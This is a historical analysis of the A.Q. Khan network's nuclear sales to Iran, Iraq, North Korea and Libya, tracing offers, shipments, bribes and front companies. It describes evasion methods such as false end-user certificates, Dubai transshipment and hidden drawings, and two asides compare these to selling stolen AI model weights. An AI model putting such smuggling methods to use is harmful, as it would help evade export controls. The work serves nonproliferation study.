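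### The uranium metal document

The papers from 1987 included a fifteen-page text that the IAEA calls the uranium metal document. Iran said that the network had provided it without being asked. Inter Press Service quoted a source close to the agency as saying that it "literally fell out" while inspectors were going through boxes of old AEOI files in January 2005. Iran gave the IAEA a copy in November 2007, and the agency sent it to Pakistan, the supposed country of origin, and asked for more information.

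Iran's explanation is plausible. The sellers' 1987 list included casting equipment, and they seem to have promoted weapon-related items to other customers. The IAEA also found no sign that Iran had used the process in the document. Inter Press Service argued that a government with a secret weapons project based on the document would hardly have left it among the centrifuge files. This argument is weaker, since Iran could have kept another copy.

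Some IAEA officials suspected that the network had supplied more. According to Common Dreams (2009), a leaked IAEA draft described the document as probably part of a larger package, but cited no other document from the network. The suspicion is based mainly on the network's dealings elsewhere, notably with Libya, which received bomb drawings. Iran has always denied receiving such drawings.

### Khan's version

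Most of the evidence on Iran comes from inspectors who could test one account against another. After the network collapsed, Tahir spoke to the Malaysian police and other middlemen spoke to the IAEA. They had reasons to play down their own parts, but their information on the dates and deliveries after 1993 mostly agreed with Iran's. Khan's account is the hardest to use, because Pakistan let the IAEA send him written questions but did not let foreigners interview him.

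Khan gave his own version in letters that the Washington Post obtained and *Khan's Story* quotes. He wrote that General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief, had made a commitment to Iran and pressed Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto and her top military aide to honour it. Khan said the aide then asked him to pack components of two discarded P-1 machines with two sets of drawings, and an intermediary passed the boxes to Iran. Beg denied bartering nuclear weapons for cash. He said that when an Iranian delegation asked him about nuclear technology in 1988, he told them to talk to Bhutto.

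The goods Khan describes are almost exactly those that Iran says it received in 1987, but Bhutto did not become prime minister until December 1988. Khan may have misdated the delivery to blame her government, or there may have been a further shipment that Iran has not declared. According to Laufer, Pakistan's government has also spoken of shipments of P-1 components between 1989 and 1991, during the years when Iran claims to have had no contact with the network. Neither Khan's letters nor the Pakistani statement is reliable enough to settle the question, but together they make Iran's claim of six years without contact harder to accept.

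### Project AB: the offer to Iraq

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a middleman acting in Khan's name offered to help Iraq build a nuclear bomb. The Iraqi papers are available in translation as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Correspondence between the MIC and the Petro Chemical Group Regarding a Letter* (1990). In a memo signed on 4 October, an officer of the Mukhabarat, Iraq's intelligence service, told PC-3, the secret nuclear weapons programme, that Khan was willing to provide a bomb design and obtain equipment from Western Europe through a company he owned in Dubai. The officer wrote that Khan wanted a technical meeting, but that the crisis made it impossible to see him in person, and suggested meeting an intermediary in Greece instead. He described the motive as profit for Khan and the intermediary.

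A one-page sheet in English headed "Project A.B.", for atomic bomb, came with the memo. According to the text printed in Truthdig by Scott Ritter, a former UN weapons inspector, the sellers claimed that Pakistan had needed ten years and $300 million, but that Iraq could have a bomb in about three years for about $150 million. They asked for $5 million for the design and a 10 per cent commission on whatever they bought for Iraq through Dubai. They offered free technical advice and free meetings every three or four months between "the two top persons". They said that two or three scientists could be persuaded to resign and join the project if necessary.

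The Day's *Saddam weighed nuclear 'package' deal* (2010), a reprint of a Washington Post story, called this a $150 million deal, but that was the estimated cost of the whole project to Iraq. Even if Iraq had bought everything through Dubai, the fee and commission would have totaled roughly $20 million.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Project AB* identifies the man who delivered the sheet as Malik Zahid, a Pakistani who claimed to work for a company owned by Khan's brother. According to Ritter, the Mukhabarat already knew the source, a Shiite who had offered his services in 1983 or 1984 while visiting holy places in Iraq. This would explain why the intelligence officers trusted him more than the scientists did.

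Jafar Dhia Jafar, the head of PC-3, feared entrapment. He noted that the programme used to ignore such proposals because hostile parties still used them as traps, and he wanted the Mukhabarat to find out how the offer had reached it. His staff worried that somebody was "testing the waters" to see whether Iraq wanted to buy a bomb. They replied on 15 October that the Mukhabarat should request a sample of the detailed design and calculations if it could rule this out and mislead the sellers about who was asking.

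A buyer of stolen secrets cannot easily tell a real insider from a swindler or a foreign agent, and a seller who proves himself with a sample gives away some of what he is selling. Someone selling a stolen AI model could prove himself more easily, by letting the buyer query the model before handing over the weights.

Iraq apparently never received a specimen, as former leaders of PC-3 repeatedly told inspectors. *Documents Indicate A.Q. Khan Offered Nuclear Weapons Designs to Iraq in 1990* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2004) suggests that Iraq may have run out of time, since the Gulf War began in January 1991, rather than lost interest. Ritter, who took part in the investigation, calls the offer a non-event, says that Jafar was not interested, and is certain that it never reached Saddam Hussein. In response, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Khan's Bomb Offer to Saddam's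 Iraq* (2010) argues that the letter of 15 October proves that PC-3 took the offer seriously.

The letters support the institute on the first point and Ritter on the last. Iraqi officials drafted a request for a sample, which they would not have done if they had thought the offer worthless. But the most senior person the letters mention is the minister in charge of military industry, and nothing in them shows that Saddam Hussein considered the proposal.

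UN inspectors found the papers in 1995 at a farm linked to Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, after he had defected to Jordan. When the IAEA asked about foreign offers in 1996, a senior Iraqi official volunteered that he kept a file of them. Whenever inspectors asked, the person responsible for the file was on holiday or sick leave, and in July 1997 Iraq told them that somebody had destroyed it for no apparent reason. This account comes from a briefing to the Security Council that Annan forwarded in his *Letter dated 3 December 1997*. In December 1997 Iraq gave some information about one offer, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1998), but the agency remained unsure how much outside help Iraq had received.

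Khan and the Pakistani government vehemently denied making the offer. Because Khan never dealt with the Iraqis in person, the papers alone cannot prove that he authorised it, but later discoveries make it much more likely that he did. The one-page offer to Iran, which inspectors saw only in 2005, listed similar enrichment technology and weapon-related extras, and Libya received actual bomb drawings. According to Ritter, Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's work on Iraq, warned that the intermediary might repeat his proposal elsewhere. The network had been shipping centrifuge parts to Iran since January 1994.

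## 1993 to 2002: centrifuges for North Korea and missiles for Pakistan

Khan's dealings with North Korea grew out of an arms trade that his government had approved. Pakistan had bought cheap North Korean weapons since the early 1970s, and missile engineers from the two countries got to know each other in the mid-1980s, when both were helping Iran fight Iraq. The fullest account of what followed is *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter posted by the blogger Muhammad Tahir (2009), who is not B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's lieutenant. According to the chapter, by the early 1990s Pakistan needed a reliable way to deliver a nuclear weapon. In October 1990 the United States imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme and held back F-16 aircraft that Pakistan had already bought. India was developing ballistic missiles, and most European suppliers had agreed not to export missile technology.

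China sold Pakistan some short-range missiles, but these went to the organisations allied with the PAEC, KRL's rival. Khan offered the North Korean Nodong as an alternative, a liquid-fuelled missile with a range of 1,000 to 1,500 kilometres. Pakistani officials inspected a prototype in 1992 and attended a test flight in 1993. Benazir Bhutto, then in her second term as prime minister, visited Pyongyang that December. She publicly denied that she had gone there for missiles, but many analysts thought she had, according to the US Congressional Research Service's 2006 report *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. The two countries apparently agreed in November 1995 on 12 to 25 missiles and at least one mobile launcher. By early 1998 intelligence agencies counted about nine flights a month from North Korea to Pakistan.

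In April 1998 KRL successfully tested the Ghauri, a missile based on the Nodong that could reach major Indian cities. The PAEC could not field its own longer-range missile until a year later.

### What North Korea received

Pakistan's public figures for the centrifuges sent to North Korea rose over time. On 17 February 2004, two weeks after Khan's televised confession, Musharraf said that investigators had found no transfers except to Iran and Libya. Yet one of his officials had told the press that Khan had signed a statement taking responsibility for sending North Korea "old and discarded" machines, with drawings, technical data and some depleted uranium hexafluoride. In September 2005 Musharraf told the New York Times that the number was "probably a dozen", according to SpaceWar's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005). In his memoir a year later he wrote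 that there were nearly two dozen, and said for the first time that they included P-2s as well as P-1s. Western governments believed the number was about 20. None of the Pakistani accounts supports a Japanese report of 2,000 to 3,000 centrifuge rotors.

According to the memoir, Khan also supplied a flow meter, special oils and coaching, which included visits to top-secret centrifuge plants. The coaching may have helped North Korea more than the machines did. Two dozen centrifuges could not produce enough uranium for a bomb, but engineers could copy them. Iran and Libya both took years to get their purchased centrifuges working, while North Korea apparently got complete machines and lessons from the people who ran them. Khan also reportedly gave North Korea a list of suppliers so it could order parts without him.

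Musharraf wrote that he learned of the briefings early in 1999, when he was army chief, from a report that North Korean nuclear experts had come to KRL disguised as missile engineers. He summoned Khan, who flatly denied it. According to Albright and Hinderstein, North Koreans kept visiting the laboratory until at least 2001, about two years after Musharraf said he received the report.

The start of the nuclear trade is harder to date. A Pakistani official involved in the investigation reportedly said that North Korea ordered P-1 parts between 1997 and 2000. North Korea had shown interest in enrichment before it bought from Khan. In 1987 Leybold, the West German firm that had also supplied Pakistan, reportedly sold it a furnace that can be used to make centrifuge parts, and one or two Leybold technicians were in North Korea in 1989.

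### Barter, cash or bribes

Many analysts think Pakistan paid for the missiles with centrifuge technology. In 1996 its foreign currency reserves had fallen to $773 million, enough for about three weeks of imports, and it avoided default only with help from the International Monetary Fund and a $500 million loan from domestic banks. North Korea had a reason to want uranium technology, because in October 1994 it had signed the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States that froze its plutonium programme. A centrifuge plant is also much easier to hide from satellites than a reactor. Hwang Jang Yop, a member of North Korea's leadership who defected, said the two sides agreed to the exchange in the summer of 1996. Some experts RFE/RL consulted after Khan's confession also saw the trade as a strategic decision to obtain the Ghauri missile.

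Pakistan could have paid cash for the missiles despite its currency crisis, which weakens the case that it traded centrifuge technology for them. It imported $819 million worth of arms in 1995 and 1996, and it says it paid $210 million in cash for the whole package, including the missile technology. That price is plausible. North Korea's shorter-range missiles cost about $1.5 million to $2 million each, and its longer-range Taepodong has been priced at $6 million. Even at $6 million each, 25 Nodongs would have cost $150 million, leaving $60 million for launchers and know-how. According to Fox News (2015), Khan said the government paid for some North Korean missiles that it had first tried to return after the 1999 Kargil conflict with India. But Pakistan has published no record of the $210 million payment.

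Successive Pakistani governments have maintained that Pakistan bought the missiles with cash and that Khan supplied the centrifuges on his own initiative. But no evidence has surfaced that North Korea paid Khan or his associates for the machines, although the Pakistani government would have had every reason to publicise such evidence. Khan may have wanted something other than money. The PAEC was in charge of making Pakistan's nuclear devices into usable weapons, and his own importance was fading. If the centrifuges persuaded North Korea to deliver missile technology faster, he could test the Ghauri missile before his rivals had a comparable one. In that case, Khan would have bartered centrifuges for missile technology on behalf of his laboratory, without asking the state.

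The third account comes from Khan, who said that North Korea bribed senior officers and that they then approved the transfers.

### The letter of July 1998

In July 2011 the Washington Post published a letter to Khan that seemed to support him. It was in English, dated 15 July 1998, marked "Secret" and apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, the ruling party secretary who managed North Korea's arms trade. The letter, as quoted by Rediff (2011), says that "3 millions dollars have already been paid" to the army chief, General Jehangir Karamat, and that another general, Zulfiqar Khan, had received half a million dollars and three sets of diamond and ruby jewellery. The writer asks Khan to give "the agreed documents, components, etc" to a North Korean embassy official, who would send them back on the plane that brought missile components, according to The National's *North Korea bribed Pakistani generals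 for nuclear bomb secrets says top scientist*.

An unnamed specialist who examined Jon's letter line by line for Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) thought its main purpose was to introduce a new embassy official, a Mr Yon. He was replacing Kang Tae-Yun, North Korea's coordinator of nuclear and missile business in Islamabad. Kang's wife had recently been shot dead outside their house. A Pakistani military investigation concluded that a neighbour's cook had fired by accident, but the letter blames the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence service, and treats Kang as the intended target.

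Khan had given the letter to Simon Henderson, a British former journalist who had corresponded with him since the early 1980s. Henderson passed it to the Post because he could not authenticate it. An American official said government experts thought the signature looked authentic and the contents were "consistent with our knowledge". A second official, from US intelligence, said the letter contained accurate details known to only a handful of people. Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Khan, thought it resembled other North Korean notes he had seen, which also tended to lack a letterhead. He had heard similar stories about payments, which came from senior Pakistanis.

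Both generals denied taking anything. Karamat told Reuters that he "would have to be mad to sanction transfer of technology" (Dawn, *Gen (retd) Karamat, Lt-Gen (retd) Zulfiqar deny charge*, 2011), and Zulfiqar Khan called the letter a fabrication. Pakistan's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as baseless, while the army declined to comment. A Pakistani official who would not be named objected mainly that the letter had no letterhead or seal.

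The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation listed more specific doubts. North Korean correspondence after 1997 normally carried a date in the country's own calendar, which this letter lacks. A careful official would have been unlikely to mention bribes in writing, especially in passing, and the photocopy was poor. The doubt about the bribes is the weakest, because the letter was marked for delivery by hand and Jon may have trusted his courier.

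The letter is probably genuine. The specialist's best argument is that it damages Khan, who released it. He had been claiming that foreign suppliers acted independently of him and that the ISI was his partner, but the letter shows him running the North Korean trade himself while the ISI tried to obstruct it. A forger working for Khan would have had little reason to include either detail, though the letter's congratulations on Pakistan's nuclear tests of May 1998 do flatter him.

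Even a genuine letter would not prove that the generals got the money. Khan told Henderson that he had carried the cash himself, in a canvas bag and in cartons, one of them with fruit on top. *For the Love of Money* (Henderson 2011) describes him handing it to one of the generals. Jon may therefore have known only that he had given Khan money for the generals, and Khan could have kept some or all of it. American officials had already investigated the alleged corruption and given up around 2005 without reaching a conclusion, partly because Pakistan would not let them speak to Khan.

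Khan had made the accusation against Karamat long before 2011. In December 2003, as investigators closed in, he wrote in *A letter written by A.Q. Khan to his wife* that Karamat "took $3 million through me" and asked him to give the North Koreans drawings and machines. The letter shows that he did not invent the story for the Post, but it is not independent confirmation, and Khan was looking for people to share the blame. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan* makes a similar objection to a statement he wrote in 2004, and also questions Henderson's objectivity about him.

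In 2008 Khan told reporters that the army under Musharraf had supervised a shipment of centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-nuclear chief alleges army role*. DefenceTalk reported that Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of Pakistan's nuclear security, called this "absolutely wrong". Khan's claim is compatible with his accusation against Karamat, who had left office by 2000. Khan has reportedly also said that Karamat's predecessor, Abdul Waheed, knew about the trade.

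### Where the image of a private dealer fits worst

For Khan's sales to Iran, intermediaries met the buyers in Dubai, and a businessman named Tahir arranged the containers. Nobody has linked Khan's foreign associates to the North Korean deals, which he seems to have handled with Pakistani colleagues. At least some of the goods probably travelled on C-130 transport planes owned by the Pakistani air force or by charter companies connected with it. Laufer counts at least 13 visits by Khan to North Korea before his confession, and military staff from KRL went with him. He was still the head of a state laboratory, where his customers could visit him, and he was buying missiles under a state contract. Albright and Hinderstein report that, of Khan's customers, North Korea is the one whose purchases Pakistan's government is thought most likely to have known about or approved.

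Yet the same missile trade could have hidden a sale that the government had not approved. Pakistan moved military cargo in great secrecy, and officials were used to not asking about it. The government later drew up nuclear export rules that exempted bodies under the Ministry of Defence. A seller of stolen AI weights could use similar cover if his government already exchanged secret technology with the buyer's.

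In 2000 a foreign intelligence service told Pakistani intelligence that a chartered C-130, flying to North Korea to collect missiles, was carrying something irregular for Khan. Pakistani officers searched the plane without warning and found nothing, apparently because somebody had alerted him. If the whole leadership had been bartering centrifuges for missiles, the search would have made little sense, unless the officers staged it to satisfy the foreign service. The search is easier to explain if some officers knew about the centrifuges and others did not. The evidence about North Korea alone makes it hard to believe that nobody above Khan knew, but no document has emerged in which anyone ordered him to send the machines.

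Pakistan was also more reluctant to discuss North Korea than Khan's other customers. Its intelligence service questioned Khan and wrote a report. Pakistan gave Western agencies this report instead of access to him, according to people who spoke to Fox News. Fox News' *New A.Q. Khan documents suggest Pakistan spread nuclear weapon technology* noted that the report does not mention North Korea.

### The American accusation of October 2002

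The Clinton administration reportedly learned of the transfers in 1998 or 1999. In October 2002 the Bush administration confronted North Korea about a secret enrichment programme and made the accusation public. A few days later, intelligence officials told reporters that Pakistan was among the suppliers. Pakistan's ambassador in Washington replied that his country had never exported any nuclear material or technology to North Korea and that there was "no smoking gun".

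In a one-page paper for Congress that November, the CIA dated the centrifuge programme to 2000 and said that North Korea had begun seeking materials in large quantities in 2001. The agency had recently found what it called clear evidence that North Korea had begun building a plant, but it did not know where. The CIA said the plant could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year once complete, perhaps by the middle of the decade. The Congressional Research Service thought the wording vague enough that the information might have come from a defector, and noted that the CIA distinguished between materials North Korea had sought and equipment it had obtained.

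A seizure the following spring supported the CIA's claim about the purchases. In April 2003, French, German and Egyptian authorities stopped a ship in the Suez Canal carrying 22 tonnes of metal tubes that North Korea had ordered from a German firm. The tubes matched the outer casings of Urenco centrifuges, and the full order of 200 tonnes would have been enough for at least 3,500 machines. The order also suggests that North Korea was still short of basic parts six months after the accusation.

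Enrichment broke the 1994 deal less clearly than the accusation implied. The chapter that Tahir posted calls it a violation, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Agreed Framework did not directly address enrichment. The framework did require North Korea to make progress in carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which it had renounced enrichment plants. The deal soon collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2003 and said that it had extracted the plutonium from its stored reactor fuel by June. In a dispute over a uranium plant, the United States had lost the freeze on a plutonium programme known to work. Even in 2006, few observers believed that the uranium plant was operating. North Korea still denied having one then, but in late 2010 it showed an enrichment plant to visiting American experts.

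Washington was gentler with Pakistan. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that Musharraf had assured him nothing of the kind was going on, and that his own concern was more with the present than the past. In March 2003 the United States imposed sanctions on KRL for trading in missiles, but the State Department told Congress that the facts did not warrant sanctions for nuclear transfers. Proof of a barter would have implicated the government of an ally the United States needed after the attacks of September 2001, and it could have triggered further sanctions. American officials therefore had their own reason to accept that Khan had acted alone. When the sanctions took effect, centrifuge parts had already been arriving in Libya, Khan's largest customer, for three months.

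## 1984 to 2003: Libya's order for a complete enrichment plant

Khan offered centrifuges to Libya three years before the network's first known sale to Iran. In January 1984 he met a senior Libyan official, described the people and resources a country would need to produce nuclear material, and proposed to sell the technology. The Libyans declined because they decided the work was beyond their scientists and industry. This account comes from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). If it is right, Khan was looking for customers when his own plant at Kahuta was just becoming fully operational. This first offer is therefore hard to explain as a way to dispose of surplus machines, though that motive may explain his sales in the 1990s.

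Libya did not mention the 1984 meeting for years. In the four-page history that it gave inspectors in December 2003, it dated its decision to pursue centrifuges to July 1995. Early in 2007 members of the network told the IAEA about earlier contacts, and Libya then acknowledged the meeting and a second round of talks between 1989 and 1991. Crail notes in *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* that the omissions did not suggest that Libya was trying to keep a weapons capability. Libyan officials blamed repeated reorganisations for the loss of their records.

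The second round of talks led to the delivery of L-1 documents and parts in January 1991. Libya appointed a committee of scientists the next month to assess them, but the deal stalled. Libya said the main reason was the embargo that the UN Security Council imposed in 1992 over the bombing of two airliners. Much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw some of it.

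### From twenty machines to an order for 10,000

Libya went back to the network in 1995. Tahir recalled that he and Khan met Mohamad Matuq Mohamad, the head of Libya's nuclear programme, and a man Tahir knew only as Karim in Istanbul in 1997. More meetings followed in Casablanca and Dubai until 2002. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published this account in a press release based largely on what Tahir told police after they detained him.

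The first deliveries came from Pakistan's old stock. Libya received twenty complete L-1 centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, but not their rotors or magnets. At least one casing had been in service in the supplier country until 1987, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). After successfully testing a single machine for the first time in 2000, Libyan engineers began linking L-1s into three small cascades. In April 2002 they moved the equipment to another site for security reasons, before any of the cascades was finished. Between May and December they ran two successful high-speed tests. Libya told inspectors that it had never put uranium into any of its machines.

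Libya ordered its main plant before it had learned to run these simpler machines. In September 2000 it received two sample L-2s, one of which was not fit to handle uranium gas, according to Albright and Hinderstein. It then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a plant of that size could have made enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. They date the order to the late 1990s, but the IAEA's later date is more reliable because inspectors had payment and shipping documents. On either date, Libya was running at most a few L-1s, one at a time, when it ordered the more demanding L-2s.

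### What the network promised

Iran and North Korea had their own engineers and factories, and they bought designs, sample machines and parts. Libya had few of either, so the network agreed to supply a complete plant. Besides the centrifuges, it promised uranium hexafluoride gas, the equipment to feed the gas into the centrifuges and draw it off, a workshop to make more centrifuges, training and continuing technical help. Normally, only governments and large companies in industrial countries build such plants.

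Libya had plenty of uranium concentrate but had never managed to turn it into uranium hexafluoride gas. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, it tried to buy a conversion plant from the Belgian firm Belgonucléaire in 1982, but it got only a basic design and the plant was never built. In 1984 it ordered a modular plant from a Japanese company through an intermediary. The modules arrived without assembly or operating instructions and without the section that would have made hexafluoride. Most of them sat in storage until 1998, when Libya began to assemble them, and it never ran uranium through them. Khan's network had no part in that purchase, but the problems that made it fail would recur. The supplier left out a vital section, and Libya did not have the engineers to make up for it.

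The network therefore also had to supply the gas. Two small cylinders arrived in September 2000 and a large one in February 2001. Tahir told the police that Khan had spoken of sending uranium hexafluoride by air from Pakistan in about 2001. The police described it as enriched uranium, but IAEA analysts found natural uranium in two of the cylinders and depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235, in the third. By 2008 the agency had traced the cylinders' route but could not confirm where the material came from, because its impurities matched nothing in the historical databases. There was enough to test centrifuges or, after a great deal of enrichment, to make one small bomb. Libya would have needed regular deliveries or a working conversion plant to keep 10,000 centrifuges running.

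The workshop, known as Project Machine Shop 1001, was meant to make spare centrifuges after the network had delivered the first 10,000. Its machines came mainly from or through Spain and Italy. Albright and Hinderstein link Peter Griffin, a Briton, to Khan's earlier buying. According to Tahir, Griffin drew up the workshop's layout, supplied a lathe and a furnace, and twice sent seven or eight Libyan technicians to Spain to learn to operate the machines. Griffin and his son Paul, who later ran the family's company in Dubai, denied doing business with Libya or dealing in nuclear equipment.

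Foreign experts also trained Libyans in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. The courses covered welding, gas handling, power systems, quality control and computerised machining. Libya told the IAEA that none included practical training in assembling or running a centrifuge. If that is true, the network left out the skill that Libya had lacked since the 1980s. Libya may have understated the training, though the inspectors' findings up to August 2004 were consistent with its statements.

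### The bomb drawings

The weapon documents that arrived in late 2001 or early 2002 explained how a bomb works and how to make and assemble its parts. They included drawings of almost every component. Albright and Hinderstein judged them detailed enough for Libya to make most of the parts with high confidence that they would work. For the rest, Libya would have had to ask the sellers for more or do its own development and testing. But the IAEA's inspectors thought Libya was incapable of making the components.

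The warhead in the design was too large for any missile Libya owned, so Khan's people probably sold Libya what they already had. The network also offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990 and gave Iran a text on casting uranium metal, so it seems to have routinely included weapon papers in centrifuge sales.

Libya said it never assessed whether the documents were credible. This surprised IAEA inspectors, given how much effort the country was putting into enrichment. They visited universities, military workshops and missile factories and found no sign of weapons work, but wrote in 2004 that it was practically impossible to prove or disprove Libya's claim that it had received no other weapon papers. Libya's account is plausible, because the country had not enriched any uranium itself and was years away from being able to, and the authorities said its nuclear and missile organisations did not work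 together.

### Who made the parts

The network could not fill an order for 10,000 L-2s from Pakistan's surplus. Each machine has about a hundred different components, so the order required roughly a million parts. The organisers decided to have the parts made outside Pakistan and chose each workshop for the component it could produce. American and British investigators in Libya later identified about half a dozen key workshops, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*.

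Tahir took over SMB, his family's trading company in Dubai, when his father died in 1985. He got to know Khan by selling air-conditioning equipment to KRL, and through Khan he met the European middlemen. American officials told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that he oversaw the network's daily operations, its shipments to Libya and its finances. Tahir told the Malaysian police that the network was a loose group with no head or deputy. He had a reason to say so, since others had described him as the deputy. He sent the payments in South Africa himself, which supports the officials' account. But he had to find a manufacturer there by asking around at a dinner party, which suggests that the group was as improvised as he claimed.

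Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), in Malaysia, had about thirty permanent staff and belonged to a group that served the oil industry. In 2001 Tahir had planned to make centrifuge parts in Turkey, but he changed his mind and offered the work to SCOPE, presenting it as an order for oil and gas parts to be delivered to Dubai. The one-off order was worth about 13 million ringgit (about $3.4 million at the time). SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of metal, which was not subject to export controls, from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The factory made fourteen kinds of stationary parts, which were meant to make up about 15 per cent of all the components destined for Libya.

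From April 2002 Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended, worked at the factory as a technical consultant. He took back the drawings each time the staff finished a component, saying he was protecting trade secrets. He also erased the drawings from the factory's computer. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. The evidence favours this finding, although it calls for caution because the prime minister's son had a stake in the parent group, as the Taipei Times (2008) reported. Tinner would have had less need to hide the drawings if the managers had been partners in the scheme. Malaysia's own nuclear experts, shown photographs of the parts by the police, could not say with certainty that they belonged to a centrifuge.

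Urs Tinner's family in Switzerland had dealt with Khan for decades. His father, Friedrich, allegedly prepared some centrifuge components himself, including safety valves, and had several European companies make others. He kept no stock and had the goods sent to Dubai and on to Libya. Urs's brother Marco owned Traco, a Swiss company that supplied machine tools to SCOPE. The family also gave Libya training and technical data, much of it from Khan's network. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, which draws on the later Swiss prosecution, describes this help as almost invisible to the authorities until Libya gave up its programme.

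**Wisser, Geiges and Meyer in South Africa.** South Africa had abandoned its nuclear weapons by 1991, which left skilled engineers looking for other work. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* gives the fullest account of how the network hired them. Late in 1999 Gerhard Wisser, a German-born engineer who had imported equipment for the South African programme, went to a dinner in Dubai. The guests included Tahir and Wisser's old friend Gotthard Lerch, the former Leybold employee. Tahir asked for a system of pipes, which he said was for a refinery in the United Arab Emirates, and offered a generous fee, which came to $1 million, for finding somebody to build it. Wisser told the police that he "couldn't quite believe it, but left it at that".

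Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, who had worked on uranium enrichment for the South African government and now owned an engineering firm called Tradefin. Tahir refused to meet Meyer and dealt with him through Wisser. The Pakistani drawings were so poor that Wisser lent Meyer one of his own employees, Daniel Geiges, to improve them. Over the next three years Tradefin built a two-storey system of pipes, pumps and valves to move uranium gas through a centrifuge plant. Tradefin did the work in an open part of the factory, where visitors could see it.

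Meyer later admitted that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, though not where it would go. Wisser and Geiges said they thought it was for water purification. A South African magistrate did not believe them, since Wisser knew the nuclear industry well. Wisser also changed his story, saying first that the system was for a refinery and later that it was for a water plant.

In May 2003 two men who claimed to be Egyptian spent a week inspecting the system. They were probably Libyans, because Libya told the IAEA that its engineers had studied the supporting equipment for the L-2 plant in another African country. Meyer gave them a list of questions, including who would receive the equipment, and got no reply. Soon afterwards he received a payment from Libya. His staff took the system apart and packed it into eleven containers, in the order the customer would need to unpack them, but the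 shipping instructions never came.

Workshops in Turkey imported smaller parts from Europe and elsewhere and assembled centrifuge motors, power supplies and magnets. Tahir alleged to the police that Gunas Jireh, a Turkish engineer who had worked for Siemens, supplied castings and a dynamo, and that Selim Alguadis, another Turkish engineer, supplied electrical cabinets and voltage regulators. Alguadis had reportedly known Khan since the 1980s. The police thought that suppliers with such long connections generally understood what the parts could be for, while newer ones often did not, because similar parts were used in oil drilling and water treatment.

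### How goods moved through Dubai

A workshop typically imported the metal or smaller components, made the part and sent it to Dubai with a false end-user certificate, the buyer's declaration of who will use the goods and for what. Somebody in Dubai repackaged the part and sent it on to Libya, as Albright and Hinderstein describe. Authorities in the exporting country saw a sale to a trading company in the Emirates, and no paperwork at the workshop mentioned Libya.

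SCOPE's records, for example, list four shipments to a firm called Aryash Trading between December 2002 and August 2003. The police also found a delivery note for a consignment addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, a company that Peter Griffin had set up. Tinner had redirected the consignment to another address, the Desert Electrical Equipment Factory. The note is dated August 2002, four months before the first recorded shipment, so either somebody misdated it or SCOPE sent more than its records list. The police believed that only Tahir and Tinner knew the arrangements for the onward journey.

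In 2002 Libya received about 16 kilograms of uranium compounds for laboratory use. Most of the bottles were labeled as other chemicals, and none gave the manufacturer's address. When Libya later named the supplier, authorities in the country where the company claimed to be based told the IAEA that the labels had been falsified.

### What Libya got for its money

Libya bought about $100 million worth of technology from Khan and his associates over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times. That figure may include goods that Libya had ordered but not received. The IAEA received detailed information on the payments but did not publish a total.

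| | Ordered or agreed | Arrived by the end of 2003 | Used |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-1 centrifuges | Machines and parts, under deals from 1991 and 1997 | 20 complete, and most parts for another 200 | Tests of single machines; no finished cascade |
| L-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two samples and many stationary parts | None; inspectors found the parts still in their boxes |
| Equipment to feed and link the L-2s | A full set | Nothing from South Africa | None |
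| Workshop 1001 | A complete workshop | Most of the machines | No complete L-2 |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes | None, by Libya's account |
| Bomb documents | Drawings and instructions | Drawings of almost every part | None, by Libya's account |

Only some of the money can be traced to goods. South Africa's counter-proliferation chief valued the Tradefin system at about $33 million. Adding SCOPE's order brings the total to roughly $36 million, although the system's price may have differed from its valuation. The rest paid for the workshop, the L-1s, the uranium, the drawings, parts from Europe and Turkey, and the organisers' profits, in unknown proportions. Wisser received his $1 million in instalments in Zurich, Dubai and Liechtenstein. A German arrest warrant accused Lerch of taking $4.25 million. Iran had reportedly paid about $3 million for its second delivery. With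 that and its earlier purchase, it had P-1s working by the end of the 1990s because its engineers could complain about bad parts, ask questions and make replacements.

The most serious gap in the Libyan order was the rotor. Tradefin was supposed to make rotors, and in late 2000 it received a special lathe from Gulf Technical Industries, but it could not get the right metal in South Africa. It returned the lathe in December 2001, and American investigators later found it in Libya. SCOPE made only stationary parts in Malaysia, so the Los Angeles Times's suggestion that Tahir turned there to replace Tradefin's work can't be right for the rotors. The network seems to have left the rotors, the hardest component, to Libya's own workshop. Lerch allegedly tried and failed to buy tubes for it in South Africa, although Libya had already paid for them.

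A buyer with no engineers depends on the seller for every piece and cannot tell when one is missing or useless until somebody tries to run the plant. The seller, usually already paid in part, has little reason to point this out. Khan's associates could buy casings, pumps and valves from ordinary firms, but not experienced staff. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya might have assembled the plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. That seems optimistic for a country that took three years to get one ready-made machine running and had no source of rotors.

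### Why a large order was easier to detect

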